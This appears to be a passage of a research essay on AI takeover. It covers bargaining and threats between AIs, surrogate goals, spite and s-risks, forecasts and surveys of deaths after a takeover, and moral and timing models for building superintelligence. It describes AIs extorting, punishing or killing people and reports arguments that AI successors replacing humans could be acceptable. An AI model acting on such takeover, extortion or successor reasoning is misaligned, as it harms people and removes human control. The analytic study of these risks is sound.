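Being able to make binding commitments gives each AI a reason to commit first. If B learns that A can no longer back down, B does better by giving in, because it loses 10 instead of 100. If A learns that B can no longer give in, A does better by making no threat. If each commits before learning what the other has done, the result is disastrous.

This can happen even if neither AI is reckless. Suppose B expects to lose 10 if it waits, because A will threaten it. B thinks there is a 5% chance that A will commit itself before finding out what B has done. If B commits itself to refuse, it therefore has a 5% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 5. This is less than 10, so B commits. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has already committed itself. Committing therefore gives A equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 2, an average gain of 4, so A commits too. If B's estimate is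 accurate, A carries out the threat in 1 in 20 such encounters.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives a similar example without hostages. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before either can check what the other has done. They could instead promise to back down if their demands are incompatible, but each might worry that a rival who knew about this promise would exploit it by demanding more.

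### Refusal and surrogate goals

B could protect its hostages by refusing all threats, as some governments try to do by refusing to pay ransoms. If A is sure that B will refuse, it expects to lose 2 by making a threat, so it leaves B alone. In the example, refusing more than five times in six would be enough to deter A. But A has to believe B's policy before committing itself. If A thinks B is bluffing, the policy makes things worse, because B won't give in and the hostages will suffer.

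A surrogate goal limits the harm when bargaining fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann first published it in 2017. B gives itself, or the successor that bargains for it, a dislike of something harmless, such as large brass cubes. The dislike is strong enough that A can put the same pressure on B by threatening to make cubes, which takes slightly fewer resources than hurting people.

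Suppose the cubes would use up 1.9 of A's resources instead of 2, and B refuses 10% of threats of either kind.

| | Threat to create minds in agony | Threat to make cubes |
|---|---|---|
| A's average gain | 8.8 | 8.81 |
| B's average loss, by its original values | 19 | 9 |
| Result if B refuses | Minds in agony | A heap of brass cubes |

A gains slightly and B loses much less, although B gives in as often as before. DiGiovanni calls a change that leaves all the parties better off, whatever their original bargaining strategies were, a "safe Pareto improvement". Another example is agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail, instead of fighting a real one. That would avoid suffering only if the simulated soldiers weren't conscious.

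A surrogate goal resembles the decoy that Arbital discusses as a safeguard against reversed goals. An AI would leave that decoy out when it designed its successor, but B has a reason to keep its surrogate goal, a dislike of brass cubes, because it draws threats away from what B originally cared about.

For this to work, A must believe that B will take threats about cubes as seriously as threats about people. If B privately didn't care about the cubes, it would refuse more often, and A would go back to threatening people. B might also bargain harder because it had less to lose if talks failed, which would give A a reason to reject the arrangement. DiGiovanni treats the exact conditions under which both sides would agree as an open question.

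Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, they take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks AIs capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because hasty commitments by earlier AIs or by people might prevent it.

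### Spite, cruelty and punishment

Baumann lists sadism, hatred of outsiders and revenge among the reasons an agent might want others to suffer, and notes that war tends to strengthen all of them. An AI might pick up such motives from human writing, or want to punish people for trying to stop it from taking over.

Even slight spite would make the threat game more dangerous. Suppose A values each unit that B loses at 3% of a unit of its own. Carrying out the threat still uses 2 units of A's resources, but B's loss of 100 is now worth 3 to A, so A would rather carry out the threat than not. A no longer needs to commit in advance, and B can't deter it by refusing. Brass cubes would not help if A's spite were directed at people, because A would still want to hurt them.

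An AI might never acquire such a desire, and Christiano doubts that training would give it one. But current models can become hostile for surprising reasons. In an experiment described on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. According to the center's *Summer Update 2025*, spite is one trait its researchers might try to reduce, but many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks backfire, so they want to check that the remedies wouldn't lead to something worse.

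An AI's spite towards particular people would be terrible for them but might not cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk. An AI that wanted revenge on everyone who had opposed it would have at most eight billion victims, unless it copied them or created new ones. Greenblatt thinks AIs that keep preferences about humans from their training could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, but probably far better than one designed to contain as much suffering as possible.

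The cruelty could also come from people. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and think it practically certain that some would inflict widespread cruelty. Suppose people received a billionth of the stars in the reachable universe, or 250 each. If one person in a million used their stars for cruelty, those 8,000 people would control two million stars. A misaligned AI is unlikely to give people this much, but even much less could have terrible results if nobody intervened.

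### How likely are these outcomes?

Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but they don't estimate the probability. They list many ways mass suffering could happen, which doesn't show that it is as likely as extinction, since extinction could happen just because indifferent AIs used up the planet. Baumann gives no probabilities either. He calls his scenarios informed guesses and warns that a vivid example can seem more typical than it is.

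For a takeover to cause mass suffering, several conditions usually have to hold at once. If four independent conditions each had a 30% chance of holding, all four would hold about 0.8% of the time. At 10% each, they would all hold 0.01% of the time. Competent AIs would have strong reasons to avoid a war or a threat that used up a lot of resources, and they could look for a deal that both sides preferred. If a single AI held all the power, it would have nobody on Earth to threaten. Few of the goals an AI might have refer to human pain, and an AI that doesn't care about pain has no reason to cause it unless doing so is useful.

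However, the conditions may not be independent. A war between AIs could encourage rushed commitments, threats and a desire for revenge at the same time. Baumann also suspects that the known scenarios may account for only a small fraction of s-risks, just as people in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. This possibility is a good reason not to treat the chance of s-risks as zero, but it isn't a basis for estimating how large the chance is.

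Shulman gives a different reason for optimism about the overall balance of pleasure and suffering. A civilisation might arrange matter to produce as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible from each unit of energy. If the two take similar amounts of energy, even a weak preference for kindness could produce far more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that an uncompassionate AI with complete control could prevent this by stopping anyone from creating the pleasure. Even without such an AI, someone might create astronomical suffering to extort those who care about it.

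People who work on s-risks reply that even a small probability matters when the possible scale is so large. By Bostrom's estimate, one star could support 10²⁵ minds, and a billionth of that is 10¹⁶. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that 10¹⁶ minds would all suffer, the expected number of suffering minds would be 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. But nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and at one in a trillion the expected number would be 10,000. Sotala and Gloor accept that a large scale isn't enough to make a risk worth working on. The risk must also be reasonably probable, and there must be some way to reduce it.

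How much weight this reply deserves also depends on moral views. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept a great deal of suffering to get even more happiness, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

The huge numbers are very little help in predicting what would happen to people alive at the takeover, because AIs would create nearly all the minds in the calculation later. Those people would have most to fear from an AI that hated them or whose rivals cared what happened to them.

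## Forecasts and surveys: how many would die

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. He published both figures in September 2025, in notes for Redwood Research that he calls low-effort and very speculative. The notes include the guesses behind these figures, so readers can adjust one and see how much the figures change.

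### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it.

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, because they care or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward them.
2. A slight reason is usually enough, since sparing people takes so few resources, but the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race with each other, or too disorganised to act on it. He puts the chance of this at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might have a much stronger reason.
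3. The chance that people are safe from expansion is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which leaves 28%.
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He settles on a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt then adds the other two causes of death. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so, and an active wish to harm people contributes another 4%. If the causes are independent, the chance that none of the three leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%. The chance of extinction is therefore 22%, which he gives as roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%.

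The 35% is an average, so it could mean that about a third of people die in each of those cases, or that nearly everyone dies in about a third of them and hardly anyone in the rest.

### If the AIs are less likely to have a reason

One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at 10–15% at most. The reader gives about 1% to values from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens who might offer something in exchange for people. The reader argues that the aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, regretting the loss of humans so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

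The table shows how Greenblatt's totals change if only this guess changes. It assumes a 90% chance that AIs with no reason to spare people kill everyone by expanding, roughly what his figures imply.

| Chance of at least a slight reason to spare people | Extinction from expansion | Extinction from any cause | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 15% | 22% | 50% |
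| 50% | 46% | 51% | 68% |
| 12.5% (middle of the reader's range) | 79% | 81% | 88% |

Each 10-point drop in the chance that the AI has a reason to keep people alive raises the chance of extinction by about 8 points. The other guesses matter much less. Doubling the chances of extinction from the takeover itself and from hostility would raise the total only from 22% to 30%. Greenblatt and people who expect everyone to die could therefore agree about almost everything except whether the AI would have such a reason, and still reach very different totals.

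No data lie behind either the 85% or the 12.5%. Both summarise someone's opinion of the arguments about values, trade and simulations.

### Estimates from other writers

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. This implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war, so nearly half of the total risk he saw of most people dying involved no takeover. He warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

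Other people's estimates have changed just as easily. For example, a participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. When asked why it was so high, the participant lowered it to about a third, and later edited it to 20%.

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also expects that if an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately and either defeat the AI or provoke it into exterminating them. That is plausible while the outcome is still in doubt. After a complete takeover, people would have little to resist with, and an AI that slightly preferred them alive could move them into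 shelters.

Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, at 29%. He gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. He says a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches (29 + 4)/37, which assumes that half of all people die in the middle group and leaves out the 63%. That would mean he assumes every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of those 63 points were takeovers that killed almost no one, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70%.

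Yudkowsky and Soares give no number. They explain on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put the chance of "doom" from AI at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If he means extinction caused by AI, it accounts for at least three-quarters of his probability of doom. One commenter who thought that share far too high gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of one-sixth. The commenter considers doom much more likely than Buterin does, but also thinks people would be much more likely to survive it.

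| Who | What the estimate assumes | Estimate | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A takeover | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | Death, or a change as bad as death; extinction within 300 years |
| Christiano | A takeover | About 50% chance that most people die | More than half of all people killed, mainly within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Levin | A takeover, apparently one that kills more than 1% of people | 89% of people die on average | People killed |
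| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods | Extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival | Literal death, even if the AI builds improved copies |
| Buterin | "Doom" from AI | At least 75% chance of extinction by 2050 | Extinction |

The figures in the third column are not directly comparable, partly because Greenblatt would count some uploads as survivors and Soares probably wouldn't.

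### What the surveys asked

Surveys reach far more people, but most of their questions combine death with loss of control. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Because of that date, the answers are weak evidence of what researchers think of today's models. About 15% of those invited took part. Critics have asked whether only a few respondents answered the questions on extinction, but nearly all received at least one question that mentioned it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

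The researchers had to give one probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone certain that AIs would take over could answer 100% whether they expected the AIs to kill everybody or spare everybody, so we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expect people to die. Two later surveys have the same problem. For one of them, organisers questioned attendees before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and asked only for the combined figure. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

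The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* avoids this problem but has the opposite one. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. This could include a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI, but would exclude a takeover that killed no one, one that killed 9% of people, or one after which humanity died out slowly over a century.

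In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about mass death and disempowerment separately. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Readers also marked the mildest outcome they would call doom on a scale that included frozen humans, a thousand survivors on a space station, and rising welfare under an AI that kept people from settling space. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. This poll has the most useful design of the group, but its sample is very small.

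| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
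| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| The same experts | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| 12 forum readers, 2025 | Mass loss of life, given AGI | 15% |
| 5 to 7 forum readers, 2025 | Disempowerment without mass loss of life, given AGI | 15% |

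Much of the spread comes from differences in who chose to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the Harvard results, adapted its question from the 2023 survey but found a median roughly ten times as high. It attributes this partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Most of the people at the summit work on existential risk, so they had probably already decided it was serious.

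### How wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others the same about any AI advance. The median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for any advance. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. The questions were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

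A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. When college graduates gave a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

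The examples may have pulled the answers down, or the percentage format may have pushed the earlier ones up, since people rarely think of percentages far below 1%. Experts' answers might depend less on the format. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and took this as a sign that further examples wouldn't drastically lower these estimates. But none of these studies tested experts with both formats.

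Questions about what follows a takeover should suffer less from this effect, because few people think the chance of mass death would then be as low as one in a million. They have a different weakness because respondents must first imagine a takeover. Someone who pictures a war with killer robots will probably expect more deaths than someone who pictures AIs gradually taking over every company and ministry.

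### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two former colleagues backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, said developers believe their technology could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)".

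Only Hubinger gave a number, and only Marks explicitly included outcomes other than death. Hubinger also said that current risks are low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

Hubinger's figure combines the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that it kills everyone. If all of the danger came from takeovers and a quarter of them caused extinction, his figure would imply a chance of a takeover within the decade above 40%. If 90% of them caused extinction, it would imply a chance above 11%. Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35% by Greenblatt's chance of extinction after a takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction, though Greenblatt's estimate covers 300 years.

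Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public will take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the figure isn't a measured frequency. Others can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rains after such forecasts, but nobody can do that for human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the danger at 10–20%, has called such figures a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

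A number can make a belief clearer than "could kill us all", which is compatible with a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. An estimate is more useful when the forecaster also says what would change it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Why They Disagree* compares their arguments and finds that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, so new evidence on those questions could bring their estimates closer together.

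## Expected-value calculations: does it matter whether people die or only lose control?

The difference between a takeover that kills half of humanity and one that kills nearly all of it matters more under some moral views than others. An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. People with different moral views can agree on every probability and still reach very different totals.

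Suppose there are 8.3 billion people and a 10% chance of a takeover. If a takeover would kill half of them on average, as Greenblatt guesses, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.5 × 8.3 billion, or 415 million. If it would kill 90%, the number is 747 million.

### Three ways to value the same forecast

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and there is no general reason to create more people. The difference between the two forecasts is very large on this view. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, reducing the share of people killed from 90% to 50% would lower each person's risk of being killed from 9% to 5%. That would save as many lives as keeping the share at 90% and reducing the chance of a takeover to 5.6%.

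A total utilitarian adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

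Almost everything a total utilitarian cares about therefore lies in the distant future, and people would lose nearly all of it in a takeover whether or not they survived. Suppose the cosmic endowment is worth 1, survivors would keep a billionth of it, and the AIs would do nothing valuable with the rest. For simplicity, treat the 50% and 90% as chances that everyone dies, which gives the same expected deaths. A 10% chance of a takeover then means an expected loss of about a tenth of the endowment. The possibility of survival reduces that loss by one part in 100 billion of the endowment if the chance of death is 90%, and by five parts in 100 billion if it is 50%.

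The better odds of survival are then worth as much as lowering the chance of a takeover by four billionths of a percentage point. By Bostrom's estimate, a total utilitarian would accept a delay of 10 million years to lower the risk by one percentage point, so they would wait only about two weeks for those better odds.

A billionth of the endowment could support about 2 × 10²² people at a time, again assuming 10 billion per star. A total utilitarian would value this highly, but would risk losing it all for a tiny increase in the chance of keeping the whole endowment.

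In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for a billion years. After an AI takeover, survivors could not regain control of the future, so their survival would preserve far less of the value Parfit thought extinction would destroy.

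Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might even prefer the deadlier forecast. If each survivor has the same chance of living in torment, the expected number in torment is five times higher when 50% of people are killed than when 90% are, because five times as many survive. If no number of good lives can make up for torment, higher survival makes the outcome worse. However, killing more people also causes more pain in the killing itself, and AIs could create so many new minds that the treatment of those minds would matter much more than the fate of the people alive now.

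| Moral view | If a takeover kills 50% | If it kills 90% | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people come first | 415 million expected deaths | 747 million expected deaths | 50%, by a wide margin |
| Total future value | A tenth of the endowment lost, minus 5 parts in 100 billion | A tenth lost, minus 1 part in 100 billion | 50%, by almost nothing |
| Preventing suffering comes first | 21 million expected people in torment | 4 million | 90%, if the 5% is right |

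People can also prefer death for selfish reasons. In the discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant thought being killed might be better than living with whatever a misaligned AI would do with humanity. The participant hoped that copies of themselves would live on elsewhere in the multiverse.

Many people hold a mixture of these views. Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, has some sympathy with total utilitarianism but also doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He would give up planets to save them, even though a strict total utilitarian would call it a bad deal. He agrees that keeping only Earth would be a huge tragedy if value grows in proportion to resources.

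### If the AIs' own lives have value

Unlike an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind, AIs that killed everyone could go on to settle the galaxies, and their lives might be worth living. Let *v* be the value of the future they would create, as a share of the value of a future run by people. For a total utilitarian, a 10% chance of a takeover means an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − *v*) of the value of a future run by people. The loss is a tenth if *v* is 0, a twentieth if it is 0.5 and nothing if it is 1. If *v* were above 1, a takeover would be an improvement even if it killed everyone.

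The deaths of 8.3 billion people could affect this verdict only if *v* were almost exactly 1. At 10 billion people per star, the reachable universe could support about 2 × 10³¹ people at a time, and everyone alive today is about four parts in 10²² of that population. On a person-affecting view, however, the value of the AIs' lives does not change what the victims lose.

Some prominent technologists have defended the idea of AI successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans need not be "the final form of intelligent life". Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Soares and Yudkowsky quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

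Soares and Yudkowsky say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect *v* to be very low for an AI built soon. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. An AI that didn't value other points of view could also prevent any other civilisation from arising within its reach. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns humans and aliens for fuel and fills the galaxies with intricate puppet shows, all of them different, with nobody there to enjoy them.

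*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that such low estimates often come from picturing every misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser. A Twitter poll by the author supported this explanation, but the poll is only some evidence of what people imagine, not of what AIs would value. AIs trained on human writing might well want something more interesting than paperclips, though it might contain very little happiness.

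Christiano makes a more sympathetic case for successors in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argues that people probably shouldn't keep AIs as slaves forever just to make sure human values win, because we wouldn't want that if our positions were reversed. He adds that we have benefited from changes in values that our ancestors might have preferred to prevent. This is a good argument against insisting on human control no matter what, but it doesn't excuse AIs that kill the people who made them.

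In a 2018 essay, Christiano imagined making an AI by simulating evolution until a civilisation appeared, then giving it power over the real world. That civilisation might use the power well even though nobody had designed it to do what people wanted. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains that he distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it would make a good successor. Christiano still preferred aligned AI, mainly because people who kept control could decide later whether to hand it over.

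A violent takeover would also be evidence about *v*, because AIs that had just overridden everyone else's wishes would be less likely than Christiano's simulated civilisation to build a future with room for many kinds of lives.

### How fast to build superintelligence

These moral views also lead to different advice about speed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while someone who puts existing people first has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the implications for existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

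In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because some people might survive it.

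That figure depends on how long the survivors would live. If a takeover were certain and would kill half of humanity, the survivors would have to live more than 80 years on average for the gamble to be worthwhile. If they lived only the usual 40 years, the highest tolerable chance of a takeover would be 98.6%, only slightly above the 97.1% for a takeover that killed everyone. An AI that just left people alone would give them no new medicine, so survival by itself does little to justify the risk. Bostrom also leaves out aliens and trade between superintelligences, although Greenblatt, whose estimate he cites, lists both as reasons people might survive.

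Bostrom suggests that *x* could also stand for the share of people who die. The simplest model would then favour a launch certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person (3% of 1,400). His later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which makes such a launch less attractive.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, it is worth waiting as long as the risk of death from AI is above

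(*h* − *m*)/(*h* + *r*),

where *h* is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence, *m* is the share who would die each year with it, and *r* is the rate at which the risk from AI is falling. A higher *h* makes waiting worse because more people die in the meantime. Bostrom sets *h* at 2.5%, or one in 40. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. With a 10% chance of a takeover, the best choice would be to launch at once, whether it would kill 50% of people or 90%.

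But a 2.5% annual death rate would mean 207 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75% of people. Most deaths happen in old age, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies. Using 0.75% lowers the threshold to 6%, and the number of people who would survive a takeover can then make a difference.

| People killed in a takeover | Best wait if survivors live 1,400 years | Best wait if survivors live 40 years |
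|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 50% | None | 4.7 years |

The table assumes that the chance of a takeover starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. If the AIs would give survivors the new medicine, lowering the death toll from 90% to 50% shortens the best waiting time by almost four years. If they wouldn't, the lower death toll hardly changes the best waiting time, because survivors would still miss nearly all the extra years of life that aligned AI could have given them.

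In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn most by testing the finished system. Old or ill people would generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development into secret military projects.

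In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse its person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer. They first published their model in 2025. A benevolent planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year with people in charge and much faster growth with AI running the economy. The planner measures wellbeing by

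*u*(*C*) = (*C*¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ),

where *C* is consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*. With growth of 30% under AI and wellbeing discounted by 3% a year, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

The tolerable risk falls so sharply because wellbeing can rise without limit when θ is 1, but can never exceed 2 when θ is 1.5. At 1.5, people are already so close to the limit that even vast wealth would add almost nothing. Bostrom's threshold is much higher mainly because superintelligence in his model gives people longer lives, whereas in this one it only makes them richer. Growiec and Prettner accept that medical advances would strengthen the case for taking the risk.

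The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich people are at the start. The model should measure consumption in multiples of the least a person can survive on, but the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make sense if the unit were one dollar a year. If people consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of 8.8%. The planner would still be much more cautious than Bostrom's model, but the exact figure is unreliable.

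Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom and assume that wellbeing is zero afterwards, so comfortable survivors count the same as the dead. Under that assumption, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of takeover. If survivors instead lived as well as they would have without AI, the limit would rise to 0.31% for a takeover that killed 90% of people and 0.56% for one that killed half. If a takeover killed nobody, any chance of it would be acceptable, because people would be no worse off than if the AI had never been built. The planner doesn't object to powerlessness itself, and AI makes the decisions even in the model's best outcome, where its goals match people's.

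*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes an intermediate position and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher risk, because they would have the most to gain from new medicine and would give no weight to future generations who could have waited for safer AI.

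### What to tell the public

Whether people would die also matters for what experts can honestly tell the public. Shulman and Christiano think survival is too plausible for anyone to call death nearly certain. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman added that calling it nearly certain could win support on false grounds for Soares's main goal, securing the cosmic endowment. Shulman thought Soares needed to check such a convenient claim as carefully as he would an inconvenient one.

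Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that he did expect people to die, and that his post was meant only to explain why an indifferent AI would kill them. He admitted that he hadn't thought about survival in great depth, because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful. He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families, and guessed that on reflection they would find they cared about more.

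This answers the charge of insincerity better than it answers Shulman's worry about checking, because a person can sincerely believe something without having examined it closely enough to present it as nearly certain. Guessing what listeners would value after long reflection doesn't help either, since they have to decide what to do now, and many of them want to know whether their children will live.

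In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano objects that the simplified message is "wrong, not that it's too alarming". He thinks a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable estimate. If he is right, campaigners would lose little by giving the lower figure.

Another participant was frustrated that people associated with the same movement kept making claims he strongly disagreed with. He felt he ought to reject the claims publicly but thought a public split would be bad for both sides, so he asked others to rely less on those claims. Habryka replied that the participant should just say where he disagreed. Habryka thought allies should share principles of reasoning and ethics but don't need to agree on every conclusion.

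Matolcsi makes a sharper criticism in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Soares had argued that people who kept control of their own world might have better uses for their resources than giving them to AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing people. Matolcsi replied that anyone who would refuse to spend a billionth of the future's resources on saving children should admit that they care mainly about humanity's cosmic potential and stop talking about children dying. He still thinks it is truthful to warn parents of a relatively large chance that AI will kill their children, because the takeover itself could be very violent.

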